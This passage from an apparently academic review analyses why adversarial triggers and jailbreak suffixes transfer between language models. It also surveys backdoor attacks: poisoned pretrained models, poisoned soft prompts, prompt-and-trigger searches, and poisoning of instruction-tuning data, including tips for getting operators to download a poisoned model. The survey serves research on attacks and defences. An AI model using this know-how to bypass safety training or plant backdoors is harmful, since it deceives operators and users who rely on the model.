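For images, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested universality and transfer together in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They looked for a single faint pattern that makes a closed model describe any picture as if it showed something the attacker chose, such as a cat. They optimised the pattern on several public image encoders, then added it to new pictures and tested these on commercial models that accept both images and text.

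Earlier attacks of this type had transferred to closed models, but each was made for a single picture. Lu and colleagues show one example in which such a pattern failed on a different picture because it relied on shadows in the original. Meade and colleagues found the reverse with text triggers, which worked on new requests but often failed on new models.

Lu and colleagues' method raised the success rate on unseen pictures by 23.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 19.9 for Gemini 2.0, compared with the strongest earlier universal attack. Because the comparison is with another attack rather than with unaltered pictures, these gains do not measure the total effect of the pattern. They do show that a universal change prepared only on public models could steer closed models newer than those in the text experiments.

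This may be weak evidence about text triggers. The pattern can change every pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, so the search can make many thousands of small adjustments. A text attacker chooses only five tokens, which leaves far less room to find a string that works on several models at once.

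## Why some triggers transfer and others fail

Triggers that Meade and colleagues found on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco but not on Llama 2. A good explanation of transfer would let an attacker or an operator predict such results before anyone tries the trigger. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most of the experiments behind them use images, or suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about the film website's classifier.

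### Gradient alignment

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* considers an attacker who may change an input by a vector no longer than $\varepsilon$. If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about the product of the change and the target's gradient, $\nabla \ell_T$. The attacker can't see that gradient, so they follow the gradient of the source model, $\nabla \ell_S$. The target's loss then rises by

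$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla \ell_S \cdot \nabla \ell_T}{\lVert \nabla \ell_S \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla \ell_T \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would gain $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla \ell_T \rVert$, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's gain that survives the transfer.

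Suppose both gradients have length 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A direct attack raises the loss by 2. The transferred attack raises it by 1.6 if the cosine is 0.8, but by only 0.2 if the cosine is 0.1. A negative cosine would make the target more confident in the right answer.

The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, but transfer often works better in one direction. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) replaced words with synonyms to mislead news classifiers. Attacks prepared on BERT and its relatives fooled LSTMs, an older type of network, 35.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% in the other direction. In the formula, such a difference can come only from the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes of any kind.

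The paper tested this explanation on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. The attacker's classifier and the target were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker did not query the target. The more closely two classifiers' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. This evidence is correlational, since nobody varied alignment alone. But for small changes the relationship follows mathematically, so the main uncertainty is whether a given attack's changes are small enough for it to hold.

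Replacing a token usually moves its embedding a long way at once, so two models could have well-aligned gradients at the starting trigger "the the the" and still react differently to the trigger the search ends with. The search also picks that final trigger using forward passes through the source model, so it needn't lie in the direction of the gradient at all.

The angle between gradients is also harder to measure for text, because language models don't share a common input space. Two image classifiers take the same pixels as input, so their gradients have the same entries in the same order. But RoBERTa-large represents each token with 1,024 numbers and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4,096, and the numbers mean different things in each model. A workable substitute would be to try a few thousand token swaps on both models and correlate the changes in loss. None of the teams that transferred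 triggers seems to have reported such a correlation.

The experiment in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that is closest to text uses detectors for malicious Android apps. The detectors represent each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none. The main findings held even though a feature, like a word, can't be partly changed. The comparison with text is limited, however, because all the detectors used the same features and several were linear models, for which the gradient predicts the effect of a step of any size.

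### Attacks made of words and attacks made of vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input itself, such as the words of a review, from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors inside the model. They propose that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks fail to transfer unless the two models arrange their internal vectors in nearly the same way.

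Their argument uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, for example a rotation. The two changes cancel out:

$$(Q^{T}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Adding a trigger to the text therefore affects both networks equally. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vector, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, but the second network's output changes by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For example, if $w = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (1, 0)$, the first output changes by 1. If $Q$ rotates every vector by 90 degrees, then $Q\delta = (0, 1)$ and the second output doesn't change. If $Q$ rotates every vector by 180 degrees, the second output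 changes by −1, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the share of the damage that carries over averages zero, with a variance of $1/H$. Its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 2.5% for a vector of 1,024 numbers, and it has the wrong sign half the time. This share is again the cosine of the angle between two gradients, but measured at the internal vector instead of the input. The two networks' gradients point in the same direction at the input but are nearly perpendicular at the internal vector, so the argument extends the gradient account more than it competes with it.

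The example explains the failure of vector attacks much better than the success of word attacks, because it assumes that the networks agree on every possible text, including nonsense. Two classifiers could agree on almost all ordinary film reviews and still disagree when somebody adds a row of button labels. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

They then tested the distinction on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each attack, they looked for one pattern that would make a classifier mistake pictures from one class for another. Patterns added to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that had not been attacked. Patterns added to the networks' internal vectors rarely transferred, and the few partial successes came from the first layer they attacked,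 where the classifiers had perhaps not yet diverged much.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests. They did this five times for each of eight public models and tried each soft prompt on other models whose vectors had the same length. Some of the soft prompts worked well on the model they were trained on, but almost none worked on another. The training was unstable, with very different results from run to run, and they say this limits their conclusions about language models.

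By contrast, soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 versions of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. These were the original and 12 copies saved during tuning, one every 200 steps up to 800 for each of three collections of example answers. Many prompts worked as well on the new version as on the one attacked. When two versions processed the same text, the average cosine similarity between their internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

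The tuning kept the vectors aligned by design, so this is close to a causal test, but the 13 versions also share most of their behaviour. A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), separated the groups less clearly because it was above 0.99 among the relatives but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of unrelated models. This is expected because CKA compares how the vectors for different texts relate to each other within each model, and a rotation leaves those relations unchanged. In the two-network example, CKA would be 1, its maximum, and the vector attack would still fail.

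These results suggest that an attacker who trains a harmful soft prompt on one base model can expect little from it on another, and the film website's review form accepts only text anyway. If the website itself has added a soft prompt to a public model, the attacker's trigger is still made of words, so the poor transfer of soft prompts is no reason to expect it to fail. The 13 versions also support premise 2 for light tuning of a chat model, but Xu and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning moved a classifier's vectors drastically.

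Attacks through text can transfer, but not to every model. In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues searched for suffixes on pairs of models that accept both pictures and text, then tried them on 14 others, without showing any of the models a picture. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model, while the part that processes pictures made little difference.

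Two teams failed to find a single picture that makes several models that read images comply with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that each model converts pictures into vectors in its own way before its language part processes them, so a picture acts like a change to the model's internal vectors. Lu and colleagues did steer several closed models with one image pattern, but it only made them misdescribe the picture, which may be easier to transfer than an instruction to ignore safety training.

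### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties that correlate with successful transfer. For each of four chat models, they used Zou and colleagues' search method to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

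Three of their four properties depend on the refusal direction. To find it, they averaged a model's internal vectors over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that subtracting it suppresses refusals. The properties are:

- Refusal connectivity, which is how strongly the request alone points in the refusal direction.
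- Suffix push, which is how much the suffix reduces that score. If a request scores 8 alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.
- Orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the vector in all other directions.
- Semantic similarity between the new request and the one for which the search found the suffix.

Semantic similarity by itself explained at most 5% of the variation in success. The table shows the effects of the other three properties, which Ball and colleagues analyzed together. Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when a property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

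| Property | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift alone had a positive effect on all four models, but the effect shrank or changed sign once the calculation included push. Suffixes that push hard probably also move the vector sideways, but they succeed mainly because of the push.

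Push explains less about transfer than its large effect suggests. If the refusal direction controls refusals, a suffix that moves the model's internal vectors away from that direction will naturally reduce refusals. This describes how successful suffixes work but doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model would also push another. An attacker also couldn't measure push on a closed model without access to its internal vectors.

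Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only one pair, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Push also had a positive effect (1.34) on transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, so few suffixes succeeded that no property had a significant effect.

They also tested three of the properties by intervention. To change refusal connectivity, they reworded each request ten times. Wordings that pointed more strongly in the refusal direction were harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewording also changes other things about a request, so this small effect isn't purely due to refusal connectivity.

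To change the other two, they added a reward for push or orthogonal shift to the search on Llama 3.2. At the best of six weights, the push reward raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% over 40,000 suffix-request pairs. The orthogonal shift reward raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, but over only 2,000 pairs. Large weights made the suffixes worse than those from the ordinary search. This is causal evidence that the rewards help, though perhaps not that they help transfer. The 40,000 total equals 2,000 suffixes tried on all 20 requests, including the request each suffix was found for. Those 2,000 direct attacks outnumber the 855 successes at the best weight, so the rewards may have improved direct attacks rather than transfer. They did not test transfer between models in any of the interventions, and nobody intervened on semantic similarity.

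A film-review classifier has no refusals, but a prompt-based one has a similar direction. Its choice between "great" and "terrible" depends on

$$\log \frac{p(\text{great})}{p(\text{terrible})} = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{great}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{terrible}}) \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}}$$

so a trigger can flip the label only by moving the vector at the blank along the difference between the two words' output vectors. Movement in any other direction changes nothing. An attacker who searches on plain text doesn't know the label words and can't aim along that line. This might explain why the same triggers did so differently across tasks, but no one has measured it.

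### Similarity between models

If two models represent texts in similar ways, the same string may exploit the same flaw in both. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this idea on 20 public chat models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts whose internal vectors were closest in each model. The similarity score for two models is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either list. If the lists share 50 prompts, the score is 50/150, or 33%.

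They then ran 10,329 attacks on every model, combining 33 known strategies with 313 harmful requests, and measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Predictions were never poor between very similar models, but varied from good to bad between dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested optimised suffixes, measured model similarity with CKA, and found that the link between similarity and transfer depended on whether the models belonged to the same family. More similar pairs had much higher transfer rates within families such as Llama or Mistral (rank correlation 0.91), but somewhat lower rates across families (−0.34). Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. Angell and colleagues pooled pairs within and across families,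 so part of their trend may reflect that models in the same family are both similar and open to the same attacks. For an attacker who doesn't know the website's base model, pairs across families matter most, and the correlational evidence on those pairs conflicts.

Both teams also ran intervention experiments. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate a target from another family, using the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and none of its answers to harmful ones. In three such pairs, imitation made the models more similar, and attacks prepared on the imitator transferred better than attacks prepared on the original source model. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, but imitation changes a model's behaviour as well as its internal vectors, so similarity may not be the cause of the better transfer. Imitation also requires thousands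 of queries to the target, which an attacker without contact with the target can't make.

Wertheizer and colleagues trained a small add-on to make a model's internal vectors for harmful requests less similar to those of a second model. On Mistral, the success rate of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also rewards movement in the refusal direction, which should reduce compliance even if similarity doesn't change. Without that reward, pushing the vectors apart still nearly stopped the attacks, but at a strength that also damaged ordinary answers. Attacks prepared directly on the defended models also became weaker in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. They should have weakened less if the add-on had only removed what the models share, so the defence probably also makes models harder to attack in general.

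### Shared training text

Models may share weaknesses because they learned from the same text. This would fit the successful transfer from RoBERTa to BERT, whose training texts overlap, and the theory that triggers made of leftover web page fragments exploit false associations learned from uncleaned web pages. But related models usually also share a design and a training method. Isolating the effect of the text would require pre-training otherwise identical models on different collections and trying the same triggers on all of them. None of the trigger studies did this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

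Two experiments offer indirect evidence about why triggers transfer. In one, attacks transferred between handwritten-digit classifiers that had no training images in common, even when the attacker's classifier was trained on only a fifth as many images as the target. Training on the same kind of data was apparently enough. In the other, Angell and colleagues showed that tuning one model on another's answers can increase transfer. This supports Zou and colleagues, who suspect that their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

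### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model processes, and each model family splits text differently. The attacker chooses a trigger as a sequence of the source model's tokens but has to submit it as text. The "alot" in the helpful prompt that Shin and colleagues found might be one token for the source model and two for the target, so the target would receive a different sequence from the one they optimised.

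The best evidence that this matters comes from Yuan and colleagues, who compared 63 text classifiers. For each target, they measured how often attacks transferred from a copy trained with different random starting weights, then how far that rate fell when the source differed in one other respect. With one of their two attacks, on news topics, the rate fell by 28.6 percentage points when the tokenization differed, 19.7 when the type of network differed, 8.5 when the word embeddings differed and 6.6 when the number of layers differed. Tokenization also had the largest effect with the other attack and on film reviews, though the other attack's rate never fell by more than 5 points.

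The researchers set each factor themselves, so this is causal evidence about those classifiers, but it may have little bearing on triggers. The attacks replaced words with synonyms, and the comparison included models that read single characters, which differ from word-based models far more than one sub-word vocabulary differs from another. Triggers kept about four fifths of their effect between RoBERTa and BERT, which have different vocabularies, while Vicuna's triggers failed on Llama 2 even though the two models share a vocabulary. A vocabulary mismatch can probably break individual triggers, especially those with odd fragments of words, but it can't be the main reason for the failures Meade and colleagues saw.

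### Overfitting to the source model

A search may find a string that exploits only a peculiarity of the source model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tested this by training a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier. Attacks prepared on the simpler versions transferred better. The paper's explanation is that the loss of a complex classifier has many small bumps, and a search can end on one that other classifiers don't have. To check this, the researchers retrained the attacker's classifier on ten different samples of data. The more its loss varied from sample to sample, the worse its attacks transferred.

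This evidence is causal for small classifiers but only suggestive for triggers. The attacker of the film website can't make RoBERTa simpler. Xu and colleagues found that going from three tokens to five helped much more on RoBERTa than on BERT, which is what overfitting would produce, but they compared only a handful of strings. A direct test would save the best string at every stage of the search and try each one on both models. If success on BERT peaked while success on RoBERTa was still rising, the later stages would be overfitting.

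Searching for triggers on several models at once should improve transfer if overfitting is the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that attacks on a small group of classifiers transferred much better than attacks on a single one. Gupta and colleagues saw no such benefit when they went from attacking one image classifier to attacking three, five or seven together, but their classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, so a larger group added little variety.

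### Safety training

Meade and colleagues' triggers gained nothing on three models, all of which had preference training. But in Ball and colleagues' tests of four models, preference training did not consistently make models harder to attack. Vicuna had been trained only to imitate example answers, while the other three had also had preference training. With suffixes found on the same model, Qwen was the easiest to attack, Llama 3.2 was the hardest, and Vicuna was in between. The kind of preference training may matter more than whether a model has had any, but these models also differ in size, developer and training text.

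Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. This may be because a search on a well-defended model has to find stronger suffixes, or because almost any suffix works on Qwen. Testing random strings of the same length on Qwen would help distinguish these explanations.

All of this evidence is correlational. To test for causation, researchers could train two copies of the same base model to refuse equally often, one with example answers and the other with preferences, and then try the same triggers on both. The result would matter to the film website mainly if the site used a safety-trained chat model to sort its reviews. Even then, a trigger that changes "positive" to "negative" doesn't make the model do anything it has learned to refuse.

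## Triggers planted in shared prompts and tuning data

An attacker who can't count on finding a trigger can plant one instead. The attack then doesn't require the public model to have a weakness or other models to share it. But the planted connection still has to survive the operator's tuning, and the trigger still has to reach the classifier intact. The attacker also now needs the film website's operator to download the attacker's model or prompt, or to train on the attacker's examples.

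Planted triggers succeed much more often than found ones. But in several of the experiments the attacker had a full copy of the finished classifier or could query it freely, so the results are weak evidence of how well planted triggers would work against closed models.

### Six tokens planted in a public model

Xu and colleagues call their poisoned version of RoBERTa BToP, short for "Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning". The attacker controls the model only until its release and can't see the website's reviews, labels or template, so the finished classifier is closed. The attack works only if the link between each trigger and a fixed vector at the blank survives the website's tuning. The link survived even with 128 labelled examples per class.

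To create this link, they continued RoBERTa's word-filling training for one pass through the 30,000 sentences, with an added loss:

$$L_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x', y) \in D'} \left\lVert F(x', t_i) - \mathbf{v}_i \right\rVert_2$$

Here $F(x', t_i)$ is the model's vector at the blank when the trigger $t_i$ is in the sentence, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the position chosen for that trigger, and $K$ is 6. Each position is a four-number pattern of two 1s and two −1s, repeated to fill all 1,024 dimensions. The six possible patterns form three opposite pairs, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Vectors from different pairs are at right angles.

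Because the triggers come in opposite pairs, the attacker doesn't need to know the labels. Replacing the vector at the blank with its opposite reverses which of "great" and "terrible" scores higher. So whichever two words the website picks, one trigger in each pair should lead to the first label and the other to the second. This holds only approximately, because tuning moves the vectors a little and real models add a constant to each word's score.

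The geometry explains much of the 99.5% success rate, which counts a text as flipped if any of the six triggers works. In a balanced two-label test, a single trigger that forces one label flips only about half of the texts, but all six together flip nearly all of them. The 100% success rate on news topics requires the triggers to reach only two of the four labels, because at least one of those two will be wrong for any text, so it doesn't show that an attacker could turn "sports" into "politics".

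To get a particular label, the attacker has to learn which label each trigger produces on the finished classifier. On the film website, this might take only six posted reviews, provided the site shows how it classified them. An attacker who will accept any wrong label needs fewer queries.

### Reaching every label

In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how many labels an attacker can reach. For each label, they took the success rate of the most successful trigger for that label, then averaged these rates across labels. If three triggers all make a two-label classifier call every tweet "harmless", the ordinary success rate is 100%, but this coverage score is 50% because no trigger reaches the other label.

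Their method lets training choose the vectors instead of fixing them by hand. It treats ordinary text as one group and the text containing each trigger as a further group, then minimises

$$L_p = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\; \mathbb{E}_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(\mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_a / \tau)}$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the model's vector for text $i$, $P(i)$ contains the other texts in its group, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when vectors within a group lie close together and different groups lie far apart. A second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text where a clean copy of the model puts them, so that accuracy doesn't suffer.

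Du and colleagues also searched for triggers instead of picking them by hand. They started from rare symbols, used the usual gradient estimate to list replacements among the 5,000 rarest whole words in the vocabulary, and chose a good combination by beam search. The search has to finish before the poisoning starts, because changing a trigger later would lose the link that training had built for it.

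The table gives the coverage scores for BERT after the researchers fine-tuned each poisoned model with a new classification layer. For POR, the older method, which uses hand-picked words and vectors, the table shows the better of its two versions. Du and colleagues planted three triggers for tasks with two labels, six for those with four or five, and fifteen for the two largest.

| Task | Labels | Older method | Learned vectors | Learned vectors and searched words |
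|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic tweets | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| News topics | 4 | 75% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 5 | 36.7% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 10 | 24.1% | 43.5% | 75.8% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 33.9% | 52.9% | 74.7% |

The search helps most when there are many labels to reach. Among the six two-label tasks, it made a real difference only for the toxic tweets. On the other five, coverage averaged 99.2% without the search and 98.8% with it. Hand-picked words are good enough for a website that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

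The benefit also depends on how the operator tunes the model. In a separate comparison over eleven tasks, searching for words raised average coverage from 69% to 84% with conventional fine-tuning, but only from 81.1% to 81.9% with soft prompts. Du and colleagues note that the attacker can spread the vectors evenly only in the released model, and each kind of tuning then rearranges them differently.

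These results also show that planted triggers can survive the kind of tuning that defeated found triggers. The planted triggers remained fully effective after conventional fine-tuning on about 60,000 labelled film reviews.

Some planted triggers are less durable. Du and colleagues found a coverage score of only 7% on SST-2 for NeuBA, the older attack that Xu and colleagues adapted for BToP. This doesn't contradict the 99.5%, because Du and colleagues didn't test BToP, and they used a smaller model and far more tuning data. But it gives reason to doubt that hand-chosen vectors would do as well with every model and kind of tuning.

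The attacker still has to get somebody to download the model. Du and colleagues suggest uploading it under a misspelt company name, or advertising it as the latest model for some language or subject.

### Poisoned soft prompts

A website operator who trusts a public model may still download a ready-made prompt for it. In *PPT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples, normally 10% of the data, contained a rare two-letter string and had the attacker's chosen label. Training therefore adjusted the vectors to do the task and to associate the string with that label.

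The attack succeeded on more than 99% of the poisoned test texts across eight tasks on BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Accuracy on clean text mostly stayed the same, though T5 lost eleven points on one sentence-pair task. A soft prompt with a single vector was enough for a success rate of about 99%, and a longer one could hold five backdoors, one for each label of a five-label task.

The attack did not require a search for the trigger string. The researchers tried five rare strings, and each succeeded 99.1% to 100% of the time. The amount of poisoned data mattered more. The attack still worked well with about 300 poisoned examples among 60,000 (about 0.5%), but when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned, the success rate was 72% on T5, 56% on BERT and 11% on RoBERTa.

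This is a weak test of an attack on a closed model. The attacker trained the prompt on the same public model that the website would run, so the attacker knows the whole classifier and lacks only the website's reviews. *PPT* tests for this missing data by training prompts on one dataset and testing them on another from the same field. For sentiment, the success rate stayed at 98% on T5 but fell to 73% on BERT and 31% on RoBERTa. The rate stayed near or above 90% for the other kinds of task.

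*PPT* doesn't test whether a poisoned prompt works on a different model. Gupta and colleagues moved soft prompts between unrelated models and nearly all of them failed, which suggests that a poisoned one would fail too. This may not matter to the attacker, since anyone who shares a soft prompt has to say which model it is for.

Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, optimised the trigger along with the prompt. They describe this as two nested problems:

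$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} L_b\big(p^{*}(t),\, t\big), \qquad p^{*}(t) = \arg\min_{p} L_p(p, t)$$

The inner problem is to train the prompt $p$ on the task with 5% of the examples poisoned. The outer problem is to find the trigger $t$ that best produces the attacker's target output with that prompt. The attacker uses gradients to list candidate tokens and keeps the one with the highest success rate. This requires access to the model's gradients and control of the prompt's training, so the finished classifier isn't closed here either.

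Success rates were above 90% for every combination of three models, three kinds of prompt and six tasks. With soft prompts they were at least 97%, no better than *PPT* had reported with arbitrary strings. Yao and colleagues didn't run their own method with an unoptimised trigger, so their results don't show how much the search contributed.

They also made the attacker's goal easier. The target is a set of non-label words that the model already considers likely in the blank, instead of the opposite label word. If the website compares only the scores of "great" and "terrible", such an attack could count as a success without changing how the site sorts the review.

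### A prompt poisoned through the victim's interface

TrojLLM, the query attack by Xue and colleagues, needs no gradients. A small language model generates tokens for the prompt and the trigger, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate high-reward tokens more often.

Searching for the prompt and the trigger together worked badly. On film reviews with RoBERTa-large, it gave 76.1% accuracy and a success rate of 52.9%. Xue and colleagues therefore divided the search into three stages:

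1. Find a short clean prompt that gives high accuracy.
2. Keep that prompt fixed and find a trigger that produces the attacker's label. This can't lower accuracy on clean reviews, because the prompt doesn't change.
3. Keep the trigger and the first prompt tokens fixed, and add further prompt tokens that strengthen the trigger without hurting accuracy.

In the second stage, the reward for the wanted label $y^{*}$ is

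$$R = \eta \Big( P(y^{*}) - \max_{c \neq y^{*}} P(c) \Big)$$

The factor $\eta$ is 200 when the wanted label is ahead and 180 when it is behind. Suppose the attacker wants "positive", and a candidate trigger gives it a probability of 30% against 70% for "negative". The reward is 180 × (−0.4) = −72. If another trigger raises "positive" to 60%, the reward is 200 × 0.2 = 40. The first stage uses the same formula with the correct label, and the third stage adds the lead of the correct label on clean text to the lead of the wanted label on text with the trigger.

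The search also works on interfaces that return only a label, without probabilities. Xue and colleagues treated the returned label as having a probability of 100%. Every candidate then scores either 200 or −180 on each example, so a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. The average success rate over four models was still 93.7%, compared with 94.9% with probabilities.

TrojLLM's triggers usually work even without a poisoned prompt. Across five tasks on RoBERTa-large, the triggers from its second stage had an average success rate of 91.8% with a clean prompt, and adding tokens to poison the prompt raised this to 96.9%. Poisoning the prompt helped short triggers more. On news topics, for example, two added tokens raised the success rate of a two-token trigger from 70.3% to 94.4%.

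Even the 91.8% result requires the attacker to control the prompt, because the search fitted each trigger to a prompt the attacker had also chosen. A website that wrote its own prompt might be safer, depending on how well the trigger carries over to other wordings.

Some of the triggers also change what a review says, so their success isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden weakness. The published trigger for film reviews on RoBERTa-large is "great", which is also the label word for positive reviews. For GPT-J, an open model, the trigger is "congratulated".

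Xue and colleagues report that their triggers and prompts transfer to other models, and discuss two cases. A trigger and prompt found on RoBERTa-base had a success rate of 98.3% on that model and 98.7% on RoBERTa-large. For a pair found on RoBERTa-large, the rate fell from 96.7% to 91.9% on a smaller, distilled version. All three models belong to one family, and the second victim must also adopt the poisoned prompt, so this is much weaker evidence for premise 3 than a trigger that works on a classifier the attacker hasn't touched.

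The attack also reached 99.9% on GPT-3 and 96.8% on GPT-4. Both models had closed weights, but the attacker searched on them directly, so nothing had to transfer from a public model. With the poisoned prompt, GPT-4 classified 87.9% of clean film reviews correctly. Xu and Wang measured 92.5% for the older GPT-3.5 with a plain instruction on a similar set of reviews. A website that compared a few prompts before choosing one might reject the poisoned prompt for its lower accuracy alone.

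### Forty poisoned examples

Instruction-tuning examples often come from many contributors, and an attacker could be one of them. *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that poisoned 40 of 4,000 examples (1%) by adding a trigger word to the end of the text. The researchers describe the labels as unchanged, so a person checking the poisoned examples would find no wrong answers.

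They used a gradient search close to that of Zou and colleagues to find a trigger word that makes the model give the attacker's answer. Their threat model lets the attacker obtain losses and gradients from the victim's model. This requirement is easy to meet if the website tunes a public model, because the attacker can download the same base. The tuned classifier could then be closed, but the attacker would still need to know which base the website used.

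The table shows accuracy when the trigger is present, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The researchers poisoned 40 examples in each case and compared the word their search found with a rare two-letter string and a word ChatGPT suggested. The second task sorts voice assistant requests into 18 subjects.

| Model | Task | Clean tuning, no trigger | Rare string | ChatGPT's word | Searched word |
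|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Negative reviews | 96.5% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | Negative reviews | 96.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5 (3B) | Negative reviews | 94.5% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | Negative reviews | 96.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Request subjects | 91.8% | 38.6% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | Request subjects | 93.0% | 41.2% | 16.6% | 17.4% |
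| Flan-T5 (3B) | Request subjects | 91.0% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 31.2% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | Request subjects | 91.6% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 22.0% |

Other triggers sometimes lowered accuracy more than the one Qiang and colleagues found by search, although they conclude that their attack caused the largest drops. On the smaller Llama 2, the rare string lowered accuracy more on film reviews, and ChatGPT's suggestion lowered it slightly more on request subjects for both Llama models. The search had a large advantage only on Flan-T5, where the other two words had almost no effect.

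The word Qiang and colleagues found on one film-review dataset, "options", also worked on a second, where it reduced the smaller Llama 2's accuracy on negative reviews from 92.8% to 23.4%. Triggers found on this model also worked on the larger one, and they claim transfer only between models from the same family. But they had poisoned the larger model's tuning data with the same triggers. The rare string also worked on both Llama models, and it couldn't have carried over a weakness found on either. The experiment shows that an attacker can plant the same word in both models' tuning data, which requires much less similarity between the models than a transfer attack does.

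### When the choice of trigger matters

Searching an open model for a trigger seems unnecessary if an attacker can poison the data, since training can connect almost any rare string to a label. BToP and *PPT* largely confirm this, as both had success rates of 99% or more with hand-picked strings.

In TrojLLM, Xue and colleagues fixed a rare trigger in advance and searched only for the text prompt. The attack success rate on RoBERTa-large was 98.1%, but accuracy on clean film reviews fell to 47.3%, slightly below chance. A prompt that made the model answer "positive" to almost everything would produce the same figures, so the search had apparently found a bad prompt rather than one that linked the trigger to the label.

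One explanation is that searching for a trigger matters more when the attacker can change less. A whole model or a set of trained vectors can easily encode an arbitrary connection, while a prompt of a few words may only be able to strengthen a connection the model already has. The 40 examples in the tuning data are perhaps an intermediate case, since they were enough for Llama 2 to learn an arbitrary string but not for Flan-T5. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differ in models, tasks and amounts of data. *PPT* used tens of thousands of examples for some tasks, while TrojLLM used only 16 per label.

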